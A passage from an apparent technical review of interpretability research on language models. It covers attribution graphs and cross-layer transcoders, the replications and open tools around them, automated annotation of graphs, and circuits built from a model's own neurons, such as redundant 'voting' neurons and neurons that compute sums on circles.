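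Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many were with features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. In a larger sample, even many of the extremely large positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

They reduced the interference by multiplying each weight by the source's average activation, with tokens counting more the more active the target is:

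adjusted weight = weight × average(activation of s × activation of t) / average(activation of t)

For example, suppose a target feature has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and a source feature has 4, 4, 0 and 0. The product of their activations averages 2 and the target's activation averages 0.5, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 2 / 0.5 = 1.2. A weight of 5 from a source that is never active at the same time as the target becomes 0. With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

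The adjustment misses inhibition, though. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and their connection looks like interference. The adjustment can also promote tiny weights between features that often occur together, so it partly measures co-occurrence instead of computation.

Connections between features are easier to interpret when the comparison is restricted to one task. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and considered only features active on at least ten of these prompts. Most of the connections between those features were interpretable, and they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59.

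### What a graph leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns hides part of the computation. On a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph for Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an attention head found this token because it follows "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter of the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option.

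Researchers can sometimes fill in such a gap by hand. In the multiple-choice example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that appear to mark correct answers, and showed through interventions that these features played a crucial role. A more general approach would attribute each attention weight to pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. With 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head.

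A CLT can also skip steps that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one path passed through seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph much simpler and reduces the risk that one missing feature will break a path. But the layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph did not. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

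The number of steps in a graph is a poor measure of how much composition a model performs, because a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can leave out real intermediate steps. Separate transcoders for each layer can also make repeated amplification of one feature look like a long computation.

Other parts of the computation are missing from the graph because the dictionary doesn't capture them. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers requires knowing that these features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael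 Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

Two broader tests suggest that short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long ones. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues then made the same changes in the original and local replacement models, and found that the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A connection across a few layers is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but a long chain needs to be tested with its own interventions.

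### Goodfire's replication

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already partly explained. GPT-2 Small receives a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue with a number above 11. They had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the model, then made an attribution graph for this one prompt. The CLT averaged 79 active features per token and had a token accuracy of 59%, in line with Anthropic's results.

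The CLT's most influential features also promoted larger numbers, but they matched the neurons imperfectly. One of the main features promoted roughly the same late years whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

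Some features followed other numerical patterns, including one that promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, the same feature was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites. This is possible, but the interpretation rests on a reading of the feature's top examples.

The replication supports the claim that CLTs find relevant features with little manual work. It is weaker evidence that later features are computed from earlier ones, because Goodfire studied how features at the last position affect the output rather than each other. Choosing the features from a single prompt may also explain why some of them are narrow. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts could produce a circuit closer to the one made of neurons.

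### Open tools and models

Few people outside Anthropic could make attribution graphs until May 2025, when the company released the software library *circuit-tracer* (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library computes and displays graphs for open models that already have transcoders, and it lets researchers test a path by setting features to chosen values. Neuronpedia hosts a browser version, along with replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

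Training a new CLT still takes a lot of compute, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take 3,844 hours.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released code for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) that splits the features across several processors and compresses the stored activations. They trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in all. They believe theirs is the first open code to train a CLT on a model of this size. Gemma Scope 2 already includes trained CLTs for its two smallest models. All of these models are much smaller than the ones people use every day, so outside researchers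 can't yet check whether features compose the same way in large models.

Graphs can also end at a probe's score instead of an output token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* to find the features that make a concept detectable inside the model. This is closer to the fourth premise, which concerns how internal features arise. For a toxicity probe in Gemma 2 2B, they made one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token, then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph.

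| Ablated features | Average toxicity score | Prompts on which the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% |

The information the probe detects therefore depends on particular earlier features, many of which would not have appeared in a graph for the next token. The result was weaker for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. In Gemma, ablating the features found only in that probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token on a quarter of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same ablation had almost no effect on the score. The model also may not use a probe's direction, so these graphs explain how a concept becomes readable to a probe, which may differ from how the model uses the concept.

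### Language models as annotators

Labeling a single graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts and the tokens it promotes, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for graphs with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for graphs with around 585.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma 2 2B. A language model read a supernode's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for the automatic groups made when GPT-5 mini sorted only the 50 most influential features. In a second test, which used example texts instead of feature descriptions, both kinds of group scored about 82%. Groups whose members have similar descriptions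 do better on these tests. People may instead group features by their role in a computation, as with the three "digital" features, and such groups could score lower than they deserve.

Patel and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment with 100 questions they wrote, each of which requires identifying a US state or a country before naming its capital. The method found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. Suppressing the intermediate supernode made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely.

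This result is stronger evidence than a single graph would be that models use an intermediate step for such questions. It comes from a different model and from ordinary transcoders, so it isn't an artifact of Anthropic's CLT. The figure of 97 may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5 mini received the question along with the feature descriptions, and the mention of Dallas could have biased it toward finding a Texas group. The interventions help check for this because their results depend on what the features do, not on how they are labelled.

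The method also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position. It can therefore help identify possible steps, but it can't show whether one step feeds the next. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to recover the structure that Ameisen and colleagues found.

Because annotating graphs takes little effort, researchers can search for circuits that nobody expected. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and looked at ten themselves, of which two seemed worth reporting. In one, the snippet described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and with more sampling the model produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may have been part of a plan for the rest of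 the name, but Patel and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

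## Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Attribution graphs have gaps wherever a dictionary fails to reconstruct an MLP layer's output. A graph made of the model's own neurons would have no such gaps and would not require training a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found neuron circuits for a grammatical task that are about as small as circuits made of SAE features. They did this by changing which units they counted and how they ranked them. Many researchers had assumed that neuron circuits would be too large to be useful, because superposition spreads a feature over many neurons.

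### Hidden units and output coordinates

The task is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find the most important units in Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the resulting circuit on 40 more pairs. Each pair has one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

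Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average and measured m again:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with all units averaged) / (m of the full model − m with all units averaged)

If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with all units averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but with the circuit's units averaged and the others intact. The ideal completeness score is 0, because if the circuit includes every relevant unit, the remaining units can't do the task.

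Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the "neurons". These are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. If the model relies on one hidden unit whose output vector has thousands of components of similar size, a circuit of hidden units needs one node, while a circuit of output coordinates needs thousands. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, with similar results in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

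### Ranking neurons with RelP

SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller after this change. The researchers had ranked units by integrated gradients, a method that moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence, and averages the gradient of m along the way. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. They replaced it with RelP, short for relevance patching, which Jafari and others developed at the same time. RelP needs one backward pass:

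1. Run the model on a sentence and record the attention patterns, the normalisation scale factors and the value of the sigmoid in each neuron's gate.
2. Hold all of these fixed. Each gated neuron is now a constant times the product of two linear functions of the residual stream.
3. Compute the gradient of m with respect to each neuron's activation, halving the gradient wherever it passes through one of these products.
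4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activation on this sentence and on the paired one. Without a paired sentence, use the activation itself.

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's gate input is 2, its other input is 3 and the sigmoid is 0.88, so its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its gradient assigns 5.28 to the gate input and 5.28 to the other input, which add up to twice the activation. Halving assigns 2.64 to each. Without halving, a path through five MLP layers would count 32 times.

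The equal split is a convention, since a gated neuron needs both inputs. But RelP is used only to choose which neurons go into the circuit. The tests of faithfulness and completeness use the original model, so a poor approximation would produce a bad score.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and the 200 includes repeats when the same neuron appears at more than one token position. Arora and colleagues argue that every new dictionary method should now include a comparison with neurons. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with neurons selected by activation, but not with neurons traced by the same gradient method.

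Still, 200 neurons is a lot for a choice between singular and plural. Either many of them carry the same information, or each carries only a small part of it.

### The connections are less sparse

Composition depends on the connections between neurons, which are harder to narrow down than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections between them on each sentence. They scored each connection by its direct effect, leaving out routes through MLP layers in between. Faithfulness passed 80% with about 100,000 connections, or around 100 for each neuron. So it may be very hard to explain how the model computes any one neuron's activation, even if the neurons involved in a task are easy to list.

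A more radical approach is to train a model with few connections from the start. Arora and colleagues cite *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) as an example. In a weight-sparse model most weights are zero, so each neuron has few inputs to trace. However, researchers have to train a new model for this purpose, and its circuits don't automatically explain models already in use. Parameter decomposition instead splits a trained model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, aiming for only a few parts to matter on any one input. Those parts need not correspond to neurons.

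### Dallas and Austin again

Arora and colleagues also traced neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For that question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

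They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" neurons did not change the top answer. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

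The same six groups appear in a different model and without a dictionary, but the researchers knew the groups in advance and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons to fill them. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The steering results concern only the model's answer, so they don't show that the "Dallas" neurons activate the "Texas" ones, whereas the interventions on Haiku did show this for the corresponding groups.

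### Whether circuit neurons have one meaning

A neuron can belong to a small circuit and still be polysemantic. In a circuit for sentences about desserts, an "ice cream" neuron that also responds to closing brackets would look monosemantic, because those sentences contain no brackets.

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". Some of its neurons fit the task well, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. A neuron in layer 19 is harder to interpret. According to its automatic descriptions, it activates positively on text about production processes and negatively on singular French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va". The negative activations could plausibly help with agreement, but the role of the positive ones is less clear, and the description may be wrong.

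Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks researchers have greatly overestimated this problem. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that most neurons have one central meaning with related offshoots, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, one of his examples is a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Another is the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata says that cat faces and car fronts both contain a V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames.

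In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole is one side of a neuron, positive or negative, so a neuron with an unrelated meaning on each side can count as two clean units. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, he estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7%. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different criteria, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the change as a like-for-like improvement.

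Nanda objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. This matters for circuits because, if a later neuron takes input from the one for "iy" and "do it yourself", the weight of that connection alone doesn't show whether the later neuron uses the spelling or the phrase, even if the two are naturally linked. Hindustan Times also reports Nanda's worry that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination.

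Another Goodfire study, *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (Tigges and colleagues, 2026), provides further support. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding sparse neuron computation in a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, and short descriptions that predict when neurons are strongly active. This does not establish whether the descriptions also predict weaker activations, where the SoLU researchers had found neurons least reliable.

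### Groups that recur across millions of prompts

Subject-verb agreement and state capitals are tasks that people chose. Shilov and colleagues, also mostly at Goodfire, instead looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together on ordinary text. They ran ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and scored each neuron at the last token by

score = | activation × gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction |

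They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together far more often than expected by chance. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of the ten million prompts should appear together on about 1,000 of them by chance. If they appear together on 1,300, the excess is more than nine standard deviations, which is enough for a link. The researchers then used an algorithm to divide the graph into tightly connected "communities", running it at six levels of fineness and keeping communities of up to 128 neurons.

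To test a community on new prompts, they measured how much an intervention changed the model's prediction, using the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. This is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of the next token and the intervention cuts that token's probability to a half, it is about 0.69. A community explains a prompt in a given set of layers if it passes three tests there:

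- Setting the community's neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting all MLP neurons in those layers to zero also gives at least 0.7. Otherwise the layers hardly matter on this prompt, and any group would pass the next test.
- Setting all of them to zero except the community gives at most 0.2.

The last two tests leave untouched the model's 17 "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than 20% of all prompts.

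Communities passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. Calling these prompts "explained" is generous, because the rest of the model still runs normally and passing in a single layer is enough to count. In a smaller experiment, 9.9% of prompts passed with the real communities, and about 3% passed when the researchers shuffled neurons between communities.

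A language model classified the communities at one level of granularity by what they do. The second column gives each class's share of the communities, and the third gives its share of the prompts those communities explain.

| Class | Communities | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
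| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of these are routine behaviours that depend on nearby wording. Retrieval and computation, which one would most expect to take several steps, account for under 3% of the explained prompts. The method may miss such cases because it covers only the last token and cannot find neurons that prepare information at earlier ones. It also assigns each neuron to a single community at each level of detail, although a neuron may well take part in several mechanisms. The true figure could therefore be higher than 10.3%.

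### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, counting from 0. The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential" with these neurons and "crucial" without them.

Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four always-on neurons gave a median of 0.053.

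A community of six neurons spread over six layers might be a chain in which each neuron builds on the one before. To find out how the neurons work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community passes its tests and tried every combination of the six. The other neurons in those layers were still removed, except for the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
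| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Losing any one neuron makes almost no difference, so the neurons don't form a chain in which each depends on the one before. The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect without the five earlier ones, so it can't depend on them for its signal. The earlier neurons don't act only through layer 14 either, since those in layers 5 and 12 recover nearly as much without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

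Simple addition could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that without the group, words starting with a vowel are 4 logits behind the alternatives, and that each neuron adds 2 logits in their favor. With all six neurons, these words are 8 logits ahead and have a probability of 99.97%. With five neurons, they are 6 ahead and still have a probability of 99.8%. The probability falls to 88% with three neurons and 2% with none. Someone who removed only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

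In this kind of voting, the model computes the same result several times instead of combining simpler features into a more complex one, so this is not composition. OPT's token detectors are similarly spread over many layers. The number of layers a circuit spans is therefore a poor guide to the number of steps in its computation. A vote could still depend on composed features, because the layers between the six were left intact and may supply some of their input.

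Other communities are less redundant. In one community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The neuron is therefore indispensable, but the result doesn't show whether it passes a feature to later neurons or acts directly on the output.

### Neurons that add

Arithmetic provides better evidence that neurons combine features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle in which it represents the months.

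The researchers showed this by transplanting activations between prompts. When they replaced part of the layer 18 activations on a question about months with the corresponding part from "6+8=", the model tended to answer "February". Transplants in the other direction made it answer an addition prompt with 14 (or 114) in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. The sum was often right even when the model got the month wrong. For questions like "twenty months after October", the transplant produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time.

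To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues located the small subspace that carries the answer after layer 18. They then selected the 28 neurons in that layer (0.2% of the total) whose output vectors lie substantially within this subspace. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The remaining errors were mostly on large numbers, so the selection probably missed a few neurons. Almost all the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28.

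The neurons form groups, each representing the sum as a position on a circle with a different period. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n / T, so with a period of 10, the numbers 2, 12 and 22 share one position. For 18 + 4, the output vectors of the period-10 group add up to a vector pointing at that position. The period-20 group narrows the answer to 2, 22, 42, 62 or 82, and the period-50 group leaves only 22. Groups with short periods help separate the answer from its neighbours. When the researchers removed the two neurons with a period of 2, which separate odd sums from even ones, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers.

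Some of the neurons work much like the gated "ice cream" neuron. On questions about the time, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other input responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two, so it is strongly active only when both conditions hold, as with six hours after 15:00. For hours, months and weekdays, about 17 of the 28 neurons handle the starting point in one input and the amount to add in the other. In plain addition, both inputs of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers, which makes the neurons' individual roles harder to describe.

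This is composition, because the sum depends on two features already in the residual stream, and later layers use it to produce the month. But no single neuron represents the sum. Each group of neurons writes to a shared plane, and the feature is the angle of the combined vector. A catalogue with one description per neuron would list the parts of the calculation but omit the result.

The findings come from one model and cover only questions that involve adding. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.
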